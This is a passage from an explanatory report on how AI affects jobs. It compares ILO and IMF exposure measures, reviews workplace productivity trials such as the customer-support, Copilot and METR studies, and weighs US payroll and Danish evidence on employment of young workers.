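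The ILO and IMF methods also conflict on real occupations. Judges average 0.31 on the ILO's index, with a spread of 0.08, and count as not exposed, but the IMF study by Cazzaniga and colleagues uses them as its main example of a highly exposed job. That study also names lawyers, whom the ILO puts in its minimal group. The two methods agree much better about clerks and telephone sales staff, who rank near the top of the ILO's index and fall into the IMF's "low complementarity" group. The claim that AI threatens clerical work therefore has support from two quite different methods.

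### Rich and poor countries

All the international estimates show more exposure in richer countries, which have more office work and less farming.

| Measure | Share of jobs in rich countries | Share of jobs in low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| ILO 2023, open to automation | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| ILO 2025, any of the four gradients | 34% | 11% |
| IMF 2024, high exposure | 60% | 26% |
| IMF 2024, high exposure and low complementarity | 33% | 18% |

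About a quarter of jobs worldwide fall into one of the four exposure gradients in the ILO's 2025 index, and only 3.3% fall into the highest. In the IMF note, almost 40% of jobs worldwide are highly exposed. The share in emerging economies is also 40%, made up of 16% with high complementarity and 24% with low complementarity.

Exposure differs widely between countries with similar incomes, which the averages don't show. Among the IMF's advanced economies, the share of jobs with low exposure ranges from 22.5% to 53.6%, so the highly exposed share can range from under half to more than three quarters. The highly exposed share is close to 70% in Britain, close to 60% in the US, 41% in Brazil and 26% in India.

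Within countries, the IMF team found that jobs with high exposure and low complementarity were spread fairly evenly from low to high incomes. Jobs with high complementarity were concentrated at the top. If the labels are right, the risk of losing work to AI is similar for many income groups, but the chance to gain from it is not. (The note feeds this pattern into a simulation of wage inequality.)

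In Britain and Brazil, more than a third of college-educated workers who left highly exposed jobs with low complementarity moved into jobs with high complementarity. Workers without a degree made that move less often. These records come from before employers used AI widely. A wave of displacement could make such moves harder, because many people would be looking for the same jobs at once.

### The gender gap

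Women's jobs are more likely to be exposed than men's, and the relative gap is widest where exposure is highest. In high-income countries, the ILO's 2025 index puts 41% of women's jobs and 28% of men's in one of its four exposure gradients. In gradient 4, the highest, the shares are 9.6% and 3.5%, a ratio of about 2.7 to one. The ratio was about the same in the 2023 index, which classed 7.8% of women's jobs and 2.9% of men's as open to automation. Worldwide, the gradient 4 shares are 4.7% and 2.4%, or about two to one, the same ratio as in the estimate cited by the 2025 Report.

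Much of this gap between women and men comes from clerical work, which employs many women and dominates gradient 4. The gap is smaller in low-income countries, where fewer people of either sex have office jobs.

The IMF's method leads to a more hopeful reading. In most of the six countries studied closely, women were more likely than men to have highly exposed jobs. India was the exception, since many women there work on farms. Women's highly exposed jobs were split about equally between high and low complementarity, so Cazzaniga and colleagues see both greater risks and greater opportunities for women.

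Gains and losses go to different women, so an equal split does not mean they cancel out. A surgeon may become more productive while a typist loses her job. *A Gender Lens on Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Cazzaniga, Panton and colleagues, 2025) found that the lowest-paid women in jobs with a higher risk of substitution moved more often into inactivity. These women neither had a job nor looked for one, so unemployment figures would not count them.

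### Why 5.5% and 60% can both be right

The ILO's 5.5% and the IMF's 60% are both shares of jobs in rich countries, but they measure different kinds of exposure. The 60% includes jobs with high complementarity, such as judge and surgeon, in which the IMF team expects AI to help workers. Excluding those jobs leaves 33%. The ILO's 5.5% covers only occupations where generative AI could do nearly all the tasks, whereas most of the clerks, technicians and sales staff in the IMF's 33% have some tasks that it could not do.

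The ILO and IMF also set their thresholds differently. The ILO counts an occupation as exposed if its tasks reach a fixed score, so no occupation would count if AI could do nothing. The IMF sets its threshold at the median, so about half of the occupations on its list count as highly exposed regardless of what AI can do. The IMF's 60% figure means that advanced economies employ more people in the upper half of that ranking than in the lower half.

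The ILO study covers only generative AI, while the IMF's index covers AI in general. The studies also group countries differently. Poland is a high-income country under the World Bank's system, but the IMF note classifies it as an emerging economy. The closest match to the IMF's 60% is the ILO's 34%, which includes jobs with only a few exposed tasks. The ILO's 5.5% covers a much narrower category of jobs.

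Both numbers measure exposure to AI and are not forecasts. Gmyrek and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper limit on the jobs that AI could affect if employers used it fully. They list obstacles such as poor electricity supply, missing skills, cost and public resistance. For example, they doubt that many viewers want an avatar to read the evening news. But they warn that an employer may need fewer people even if AI can do only part of each job.

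### How the assessments used the 60%

The 2026 Report by Bengio and colleagues states that 60% of jobs in advanced economies are "highly exposed". This accurately repeats the IMF note's category, but readers are unlikely to guess that "highly" means above the median of a ranking, or that 27 of the 60 percentage points are jobs in which, according to the note, AI is expected mainly to support people. The other 33 points are jobs with low complementarity. They are the better figure for discussing displacement, though they indicate only a higher likelihood of replacement.

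The wording of the 2025 Report is harder to defend, because it said that "today's" general-purpose AI systems could affect these jobs. The exposure index dates from 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, and measures the overlap between abilities and broad types of AI. Nobody tested 2024 systems on the work of judges or clerks to arrive at 60%. The Interim Report strayed further from the source by tying the figure to language models, which are only one part of what the index covers.

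Because the figure depends on a median, better AI raises it only by changing which occupations rank above the middle. New calculations might therefore not have moved it, and its staying at 60% through three editions is no evidence that exposure has levelled off. The ILO's index would have suited reports on general-purpose AI better, since it covers generative AI and can rise as the technology improves.

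Other UN bodies have overstated the ILO's findings in an optimistic direction. The UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) summarized the ILO's 2023 study under the headline *AI is more likely to improve the quality of jobs*, which the study does not support. According to the summary itself, the greatest impact will probably be on job quality, notably work intensity and workers' autonomy. Both could get worse, and exposure scores cannot show whether they will.

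### How quickly the scores age

The average score across all occupations on the ILO's index barely changed between 2023 and 2025, moving from 0.30 to 0.29, but scores fell for clerical jobs and rose for digital ones. GPT-4 had given some clerical tasks, such as taking meeting notes and scheduling appointments, scores of up to 0.9. After two years of practical experience, the researchers decided that these scores had been too optimistic, because the tasks still took considerable human effort. Scores rose for web developers, database specialists and financial analysts as AI models became able to handle images, sound and simple multi-step work.

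The revision shows how much the scores depend on when they are made. Gmyrek and colleagues call their results a static snapshot of the start of 2025, and AI agents have improved a great deal since then. Meeting notes, whose score seemed too high in 2025, may now deserve 0.9. To address this, the researchers designed a scoring system that they can easily run again, so that users can follow an occupation from one exposure gradient to the next.

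The IMF's labels can also become outdated because complementarity depends on what people will accept. Pizzinelli and colleagues concede that it may protect fewer jobs as AI becomes more accurate and people trust it more. The arbitrator's complementarity of 0.7 would drop if people came to accept rulings from AI, even if the job's tasks stayed the same. Acceptance may also vary by country. In a low-income country with few doctors, patients may accept a diagnosis from AI long before patients in Switzerland do.

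### Whose tasks are on the list

The studies by Eloundou and colleagues and by the IMF both rely on O\*NET, which describes American jobs. The IMF study applies the results to 142 countries by assuming that people with the same job title do similar work everywhere, but acknowledges that this may not hold. For example, a bookkeeper in Chicago may work entirely on a screen, while one in a village shop keeps a paper ledger that a chatbot can't fill in.

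The ILO's researchers avoided O\*NET for this reason. When they scored both the 29,753 Polish tasks and the shorter international list, the two sets of occupation scores had a correlation of 0.92. This suggests that the choice of list made little difference, but it is weaker evidence that the scores apply to poorer countries, because the survey respondents all worked in Poland and the same AI system scored both lists.

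*Workers' exposure to AI across development* (2025) gives direct evidence that the assumption matters. It found that about 47% of the variation in exposure between countries came from differences in the tasks people do within the same occupation, mainly because some workers use computers much more than others. Another edition of the study puts this share at 78%, so the exact figure is uncertain. Both editions found that standard estimates understate the gap in exposure between rich and poor countries. Exposure in low-income countries may therefore be well below the IMF's estimate of 26%.

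Informal work is hard to assess because it leaves few official records. The US employment data that Eloundou and colleagues used mostly leave out self-employed and undocumented workers. The ILO's classification includes subsistence farmers and street vendors, almost all of them in the "not exposed" group, but they could still be affected if displaced office workers started competing with them. In Brazil, Cazzaniga and colleagues found that only about 20% of workers who moved from highly exposed to less exposed jobs also moved into informal work, though they caution that other countries may differ.

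Even a perfect list of a job's tasks would not show how long each one takes. The ILO's index counts all tasks equally, so a report that an arbitrator files once a year has the same weight as the daily hearings. Eloundou and colleagues tried weighting tasks by importance and found little change overall, though they admit that equal weights give some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers. They also raise the more basic possibility that a job is more than the sum of its listed tasks, because people rely on knowledge that nobody wrote down. If so, the whole method loses much of its value.

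### Records of what people do with AI

A newer type of measure is based on how people actually use AI. An AI company can sample conversations with its chatbot, match each one to a task on a list such as O\*NET, and count how often each task comes up. Anthropic has done this with Claude conversations since 2025. The conversations can also show whether people hand over a whole task or go back and forth with the model, which is a rough guide to whether AI displaces or augments workers.

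If usage records show thousands of people drafting legal rulings with a chatbot, researchers don't have to guess whether AI can be used for that task. But the records cover only one company's customers, and they identify the task more reliably than the user's job. A request to draft a ruling on a rent dispute could come from an arbitrator, a tenant who wants to see how the case might go, or a law student. Low use can mean that AI does the task badly, that the office forbids it, or that nobody has tried it.

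Exposure scores and usage records are most useful together. If a task has high exposure but little recorded AI use, change may still be coming. Neither source shows what happened to the worker afterwards.

### Does exposure predict job losses?

Exposure in the general sense covers both help and replacement, so it does not predict whether an occupation will grow or shrink. Bank tellers are the classic example of an exposed occupation that grew. Cash machines took over much of their routine work in the 1990s but also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and needed more tellers to advise customers. In the ILO's 2025 index, tellers are in gradient 3.

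The finer labels do imply which exposed jobs should fare worse. If the IMF's complementarity index works, demand should hold up better for judges than for clerks, though both are highly exposed. If the ILO's gradients work, employment should weaken in gradient 4 before gradient 1. A fair test needs scores that were produced before employment changed. The 2021 index can therefore be tested on all employment changes since ChatGPT's release, while the ILO's 2025 scores can only be tested on changes that came after them.

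The employment studies that the assessments cite have so far found mixed results on whether exposure predicts changes in employment. Such results can depend on the choice of exposure index. For example, a study using the IMF's measure would put young lawyers in the exposed group, while one using the ILO's gradients would put them in the comparison group. If hiring of young lawyers fell, the study using the IMF's measure would find a larger effect of AI than the other, even if both used the same payroll records.

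## Experiments on productivity at work

Experiments measure what people achieve when they use AI, whereas exposure scores are judgements about what AI could do. Researchers give an AI tool to some workers and not to others, then compare the two groups' speed or quality of work. If they assign the tool at random, as in a drug trial, the groups should otherwise be alike, so the tool probably caused any large difference.

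According to the 2026 Report, AI usually raises productivity by 20% to 60% in controlled studies and by 15% to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces. Bengio and colleagues cite *AI and jobs*, a 2025 literature review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, for these ranges. Most of the experiments in the review tested OpenAI's GPT models from 2024 or earlier, so the ranges describe older tools.

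The ranges also mix two measures. Some studies report how much less time a task took, and others report how much more people produced per hour. A worker who needs 50% less time per task can do twice as many tasks in an hour, so the same improvement is 50% by the first measure and 100% by the second. The best-known controlled studies measured time and the best-known workplace studies measured output, so the gap between laboratory and workplace results is probably wider than the ranges suggest.

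### The early studies

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied customer support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. From late 2020, their employer gave some of them an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. The average gain in issues resolved per hour was 14% in the 2023 draft and 15% in the version published in 2025.

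Managers chose which agents got the assistant and when, and they tended to choose stronger ones. Agents who later got it resolved 2.0 issues an hour beforehand, compared with 1.7 for those who never did. The study was therefore not a randomised trial, although del Rio-Chanona and colleagues list it as one. To account for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each agent's change in output with that of agents who did not have the assistant at the time. The gain was 24% when they adjusted only for month and location, and 15% when they also adjusted for time in the job and differences between agents. The employer had run a randomised pilot with about 50 agents, but the researchers had no data on who was in its control group.

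The coding result comes from a much smaller experiment. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), researchers hired 95 freelance programmers, mostly from India and Pakistan, to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the others took. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 21% to 89%. The averages leave out 25 people who did not finish. According to the review, the experiment found no decline in code quality, but the researchers checked only whether the server passed 12 tests.

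Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe two trials from 2023, one on professional writing and one on consulting. In the writing trial, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals short assignments such as press releases and delicate emails. People with ChatGPT finished about 40% faster and got grades about 18% higher. More than two thirds of them handed in the chatbot's text unchanged, so the trial measured ChatGPT's writing at least as much as theirs.

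In the other trial, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave GPT-4 to some of 758 management consultants. On a task to develop and market a new product, consultants with GPT-4 worked 23% to 28% faster and their work scored about 40% higher. On a second task, which required combining figures and other material into a recommendation, consultants with GPT-4 were also faster but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Their recommendations still read better, which would make the errors harder for a client to spot.

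### Newer trials, including a slowdown

Larger workplace trials have since found average gains, though the estimates are less precise than the headline figures suggest. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined randomised trials of a coding assistant at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks with the assistant, but the standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

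A trial of Microsoft's office assistant covered 7,137 workers in 66 large firms. Regular users spent 31% less time on email, which saved them 3.6 hours a week, or 9% of a 40-hour week. The number of documents they produced did not change. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) reports that workers with access used the assistant in only 41% of the weeks studied, on average.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) found that customer service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba finished chats sooner and got better ratings with AI. But customers were no less likely to come back with the same problem, so output may have risen less than speed did.

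In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, found that AI slowed down 16 developers. They worked on 246 tasks in software projects they had known for five years on average, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could, but afterwards believed that AI had made them 20% faster. The freelancers in the Copilot experiment instead underestimated their gain, guessing 35% when the measured gain was 55.8%. Surveys that ask workers whether AI helps them, like the OECD survey in the Interim Report, are therefore weak evidence about productivity.

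The slowdown finding is already out of date. METR (2026) began a new trial in August 2025, by which time more developers were using AI agents to write code. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the original group and 4% less for 47 new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers even these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks in which AI was not allowed. Others refused to take part, possibly also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The trial missed the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI, so the true speed-up is probably larger. A fair comparison group will be harder to find as AI becomes more useful. Agents also make time harder to record,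 since a developer can work on something else while an agent runs.

### Do less experienced workers still gain most?

In the customer service study, less skilled agents resolved 30% more issues per hour with the assistant (34% in the 2023 draft), while the best agents gained little and the quality of their chats fell slightly. The assistant was trained on past chats, with extra weight on those of top performers, so newcomers could learn their methods from it. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

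This could narrow pay gaps within the occupation. Suppose an experienced agent resolves three issues an hour and a newcomer two. If the newcomer improves by 30% and the experienced agent not at all, the experienced agent's lead shrinks from 50% to 15%. Managers told Brynjolfsson and colleagues that bonuses for meeting targets made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's pay, so the newcomer should earn more. But the employer could raise the targets, and the researchers had no data on individual pay. Companies also don't generally pay top agents for the chats used to train the assistant.

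Later trials have repeated the result only in part. In the tables of the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, seven of the ten trials on simple tasks that reported who gained found narrower skill gaps. So did four of the six on complex tasks, although in consulting the gap narrowed only on the task that suited GPT-4. These counts give little support to the common explanation that AI narrows skill gaps on simple tasks and widens them on complex ones.

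Whether workers have to judge the AI's advice for themselves seems to matter more. Among 640 small business owners in Kenya, an AI adviser on WhatsApp made no difference on average. Owners who were already doing well increased their revenue by about 15%, while the revenue of weaker owners fell by 8%. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but the weaker owners tended to follow generic suggestions such as cutting prices. The successful ones picked advice that fitted their business, such as using a better detergent at a car wash.

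How an employer divides the work also matters. In a telemarketing trial, a chatbot made the first contact and passed only interested customers to the sales staff. Conversations with these customers were harder, so weaker staff slowed down and reported stress, while skilled staff sold more.

Two trials from 2026 differ on who benefits most from AI. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and Galiani (2026) gave 1,174 adults a business problem to solve, and AI helped people with less education considerably more than it helped the better educated. When everyone then worked without AI, the gap between education levels reappeared. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) had people study a technical subject and found that neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would benefit. The benefit depended on skill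 at questioning the AI and checking its answers, and people who lacked this skill gained little or even did worse. AI may therefore narrow gaps between colleagues that come from education while creating a new one based on skill at using AI.

### Why higher productivity does not settle employment

Whether AI raises or lowers employment depends on demand, as in the translation office, and the same calculation works for the smaller gains in these trials. If each worker produces 25% more per hour, the hours of work an employer needs, compared with before, are

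(1 + growth in demand) ÷ 1.25.

| Growth in demand | Hours of work needed |
|---|---|
| None | 20% fewer |
| 10% | 12% fewer |
| 25% | No change |
| 40% | 12% more |

Demand usually grows because the price falls. If wages are a company's only cost, a 25% productivity gain cuts the cost of each unit by 20%. If the company passes the full saving on to customers, hours worked stay the same when they buy 25% more, which leaves their total spending unchanged (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). If wages are only half of its costs, the price can fall by just 10%, but customers would still have to buy 25% more to keep hours the same. A company with few competitors may not cut its price at all.

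Customers may well want much more software if it gets cheaper. But people contact technical support when something goes wrong, and cheaper support does not make that happen more often. If the number of questions stays the same, a 15% productivity gain means the company needs 13% fewer hours of agents' time.

It might not have to dismiss anyone. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that 60% of contact centre agents leave each year, so a company could shrink its staff by not replacing some of them. The loss would then fall on applicants who never get an interview. (Falling employment among young workers in exposed jobs would fit this pattern, but it can have other causes.)

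### Automating expert tasks and novice tasks

The 2026 Report's finding that the effect of automation depends on which tasks it removes comes from *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), a study of how earlier automation changed American occupations rather than an experiment with AI. According to MIT Sloan, a business school, Autor and Thompson used the wording of task descriptions to measure the expertise in more than 300 occupations between 1980 and 2018. Specialised terms, such as those for operating diagnostic imaging equipment, indicated more expertise than plain ones, such as those for greeting customers.

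Pay rose and employment fell where automation removed the simpler tasks, and the reverse happened where it removed the expert ones. Taxi drivers, for example, once needed detailed knowledge of local streets that few people had. Satellite navigation made that knowledge much less valuable, so many more people could drive for a living, which put downward pressure on pay.

The number of tasks a job loses is therefore a poor predictor of what happens to its workers. In *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over routine tasks in both occupations, but the effects on pay and employment ran in opposite directions.

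If the pattern holds for AI, an assistant that supplies the knowledge of the best support agents would tend to open the job to more people and lower its pay, because it automates the expert part of the work. The pay gap between newcomers and experienced agents could then close mainly because the experienced agents earn less, so narrower skill gaps may be less welcome than they sound. An assistant that handles only routine questions would tend to open the job to fewer people and raise its pay.

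This is still an inference from four decades in which software mostly followed explicit rules. Generative AI can take over simple and expert tasks in the same job at once, and the historical averages are little help in predicting which effect would then be stronger.

### Rival firms, hiring and later years

A trial compares workers while the market stays much the same. If only one customer-support company adopts AI, it can cut prices, win contracts from rivals and hire more agents while they lay theirs off. If all of them adopt it, none gains an advantage, and total employment depends on how many more questions customers ask. A trial inside one company cannot distinguish between these cases, and adding up the results of such trials does not give an estimate of productivity across the economy.

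The experiments also leave out employers' most important decisions. After a productivity gain, employers may hire more novices, hire none, or buy a system that replaces the whole team. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that they could not observe wages, overall demand for labour or the skills of new recruits. A randomised trial of employers' decisions would have to assign AI to entire companies, or even industries, and follow them for years.

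Most trials last minutes or months, too short to show whether people learn from AI or forget what they knew. The evidence so far is mixed. The support agents still worked faster when software failures cut off their AI assistant than they had before they first got it, so they had apparently learned something. But in a study cited by Bengio and colleagues, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI had dropped by 6% three months after AI support was introduced.

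The AI may also get worse. Over time, the best support agents followed its suggestions more often, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If they stop working out their own answers, later versions of the assistant will have fewer good examples to learn from when customers bring a new problem.

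## Employment and pay records since ChatGPT

Payroll and tax records show whom employers hired, whom they let go and what they paid, which productivity trials do not measure. Economists have used these records to look for effects of AI since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They have found no fall in total employment. In the United States, however, young people in occupations exposed to AI have fallen behind other young people, and the gap was still growing in mid-2026. Economists disagree about how much of the gap AI caused.

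### Young workers on US payrolls

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that stayed in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. They used the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues to sort occupations into five groups, from least to most exposed.

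Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. The headline figure combines the two changes:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81.

Employment of young people in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs. Almost half of this shortfall comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, which include manual labour, cleaning and some work in health care, so the 19% is not the share of young people who lost a job.

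Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018. The change in young workers' employment was 17.9 percentage points lower in the most exposed fifth, with a standard error of 3.6 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 25 points. For workers aged 35 to 40, the gap was almost exactly zero.

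Employers adjusted mainly by hiring fewer young people. Young workers also became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones.

The study also used records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand whole tasks to the model. An increase of one standard deviation in this kind of use was associated with a 9.8% fall in employment (standard error 1.8 points). Use that complements workers had no clear link with employment among young people and a small positive link among workers over 40. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence on how AI might cause the gap, because higher interest rates or remote work would not obviously produce this pattern. But tasks that people readily delegate to a chatbot may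 also be easy to send abroad or to automate with ordinary software.

### Why the total hardly moved

Total employment in the ADP sample grew by about 6% over the same period, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Bharat Chandar, one of the three researchers who found the large gap for young workers, had already looked for an overall effect in a 2025 study using the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises that study as finding no systematic difference in employment patterns between more and less exposed occupations.

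The two results are consistent because the young group is small. A group of 1,000 workers that matched the ADP sample would include 90 aged 22 to 25.

| Group | November 2022 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, more exposed jobs | 51 | 45 | −6 |
| Aged 22–25, less exposed jobs | 39 | 43 | +4 |
| Everyone else | 910 | 972 | +62 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,060 | +60 |

Six fewer jobs are 0.6% of the original workforce, and growth elsewhere hides the loss completely. Young people would have had 56 jobs if exposed occupations had kept pace, but even by that measure the shortfall is 11 jobs, or about 1% of the workforce. Flat total employment is therefore weak evidence about people looking for their first job.

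### Government data

The ADP sample overrepresents large firms, manufacturing and occupations exposed to AI, compared with the US economy. The Stanford team publishes occupation-level results every month, but the underlying records are proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the analysis and public data are the best available check on it.

Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, used US Census Bureau data that link employers with their employees. In the most exposed fifth of industries, taken state by state, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, after statistical adjustment. This was mainly because hiring began to fall immediately. That timing makes AI a less likely explanation, since few employers can have reorganised their work around a chatbot within three months. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Brynjolfsson's institute, cautions in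 its *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) that some of these trends may predate ChatGPT.

The most recent figures, from November 2026, are in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026). Meng and Chen measured how far young people's employment in exposed jobs fell behind their employment in other jobs, then subtracted the same gap for older workers. In the Census data, through the end of 2025, the relative decline was about 16%, with a plausible range of 8% to 24%.

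In the household survey, which ran to September 2026, the relative decline was about 12%, but the number of young people in exposed jobs had hardly changed. The estimate also depends heavily on the method. When Meng and Chen weighted every combination of occupation and state equally, regardless of how many people worked in it, the decline shrank to 2% and they could no longer distinguish it from zero.

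The American Community Survey, a larger government survey, gives more reason for caution. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that from 2022 to 2024, the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of jobs was 13.2 points at ADP's clients but only 2.2 points in this survey, which is within the margin of error. The two sources agreed closely in professional, information and financial services, where the gaps were 23 and 21 points. They differed most in education, health and public administration. In the survey, young people's employment in those sectors grew much faster in exposed jobs than in other jobs, while in ADP's data it grew slightly slower. A change in how the Census Bureau weights respondents explains part of the discrepancy.

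Evidence from outside ADP therefore supports the direction of the gap reasonably well, especially for office work, but not its size. The 19% figure is probably too high for the country as a whole.

### Rival explanations

Junior hiring could have weakened for reasons other than AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these by adjusting for other characteristics of occupations and checking whether the gap between the fifths most and least exposed to AI remained.

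| Adjustment | Gap for ages 22–25, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of job adverts that offer remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, remote-work adverts and degrees together | −8.0 | 5.7 |

**Interest rates.** The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and firms often postpone hiring when borrowing gets expensive. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet's critique of the payroll study, EIG's *Looking for the Ladder*, suggested testing for this effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did so using estimates of how strongly each occupation had reacted to past rate changes. Occupations exposed to AI were less sensitive to rates on average, partly because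 some work with little exposure, such as construction, depends heavily on them. Adjusting for rates made almost no difference to the study's results.

The paper acknowledges that this test relies on estimates from before 2020 that mainly reflect industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 interest rate increases affected software or consulting firms. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline through mid-2025 to interest rates, but finds no sign that they explain the sudden drop in hiring. A stronger argument against interest rates as the explanation is that the gap kept growing after they had stabilised and begun to fall.

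**Over-hiring and taxes.** Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back in 2022 and 2023. From 2022, US companies could also no longer deduct the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they paid for it, which made developers more expensive to employ. If these changes explained the gap, it should shrink a lot when the technology sector is excluded. The gap was essentially unchanged when Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed all computer occupations, and only slightly smaller when they removed technology firms. This is good evidence against a cause confined to technology, though other employers may have over-hired office staff too.

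In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says the decline in junior hiring began about six months before ChatGPT's release and concludes that the cause is "something else". In the payroll data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed early in the pandemic. It peaked in mid-2020 and had lost the whole gain by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Since then it has fallen by about 17 points more.

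Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a return to normal after over-hiring should have ended in late 2022, when the gap was back at its level of 2018 and 2019. That is a fair reply, but the decline did not speed up when ChatGPT arrived. It averaged about 0.45 points a month from mid-2020 to November 2022 and about 0.40 points a month afterwards. Either AI began driving the decline just as the pandemic boom finished unwinding, or some slower change was driving it the whole time.

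**Remote work.** New employees learn less from colleagues they never meet, so firms with many remote workers may prefer experienced staff. The economists Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and low junior hiring became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found the link. Lambert and Schindler had used online professional profiles and job adverts, and defined "junior" by role instead of age, so the disagreement, which remains unresolved, may come from the data.

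Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the gap. In the sample that starts in 2021, the gap falls from 19.3 to 5.9 points and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted teaching during the pandemic. Alternatively, AI may be good at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

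Brynjolfsson and colleagues separated occupations by their share of graduates. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, young people's employment fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, a pattern that schooling alone cannot easily explain. In occupations where more than 70% have a degree, employment fell overall and exposure made much less difference. This is a problem for the AI explanation, because worries about entry-level work mostly concern graduate jobs.

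EPI's *Class of 2026* (2026) attributes young graduates' difficulties to a low hiring rate across the economy, and finds no large AI-related losses in high-tech industries. A hiring slump is hardest on people who do not yet have a job. It could also hit occupations exposed to AI harder, because more of their workers start at 22 or later, after a degree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations also appears among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree.

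The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* tested five possible reasons for rising unemployment among young workers, including falling demand for labour and rising demand for AI skills. According to Higher Ed Dive, the economists Rodgers and Kassens linked about a third of the rise among 18- to 24-year-olds to demand for AI skills. Their measure counts job adverts that ask for such skills and, as CIO Dive notes, does not show whether firms are automating work. An employer that wants applicants who can build AI tools makes it harder for young people to get hired, but is not necessarily replacing workers.

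**Earlier recessions.** Meng and Chen applied today's exposure scores to the downturns of 2001 and 2008–09 and found relative declines for young workers of about 15% and 18%, close to the recent 16%. Chatbots can't explain those earlier declines, so young people in these industries seem to be vulnerable whenever employers become cautious. But in the earlier downturns exposed industries cut older workers as well, whereas this time older workers' employment held steady or rose slightly. The recent decline is also unusually large for a period without a recession.

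Together, these tests make it unlikely that interest rates or a slump in the technology sector explains the whole gap. They do much less to rule out changes in graduate employment that began before ChatGPT. AI is a plausible cause of part of the gap, but no study has yet isolated that part.

### Denmark: comparing users with non-users

Most of the US evidence compares occupations by what AI could do in them, but Danish data also show what people and firms actually did with it. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, journalists and teachers. The survey, held in late 2024, drew replies from 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark then linked the answers to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation.

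Humlum and Vestergaard compared chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use with people who did not use chatbots and whose employers did not encourage it. The first group earned about 9% more, but had also earned more before ChatGPT existed, so they compared how each group's pay and hours changed after November 2022. They found no difference by December 2024, and their margins of error rule out average effects larger than 2%. This held even for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day.

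Total hours worked also did not change at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, relative to other workplaces, again with a margin of about 2%. Hiring, departures and the share of early-career staff did not change either.

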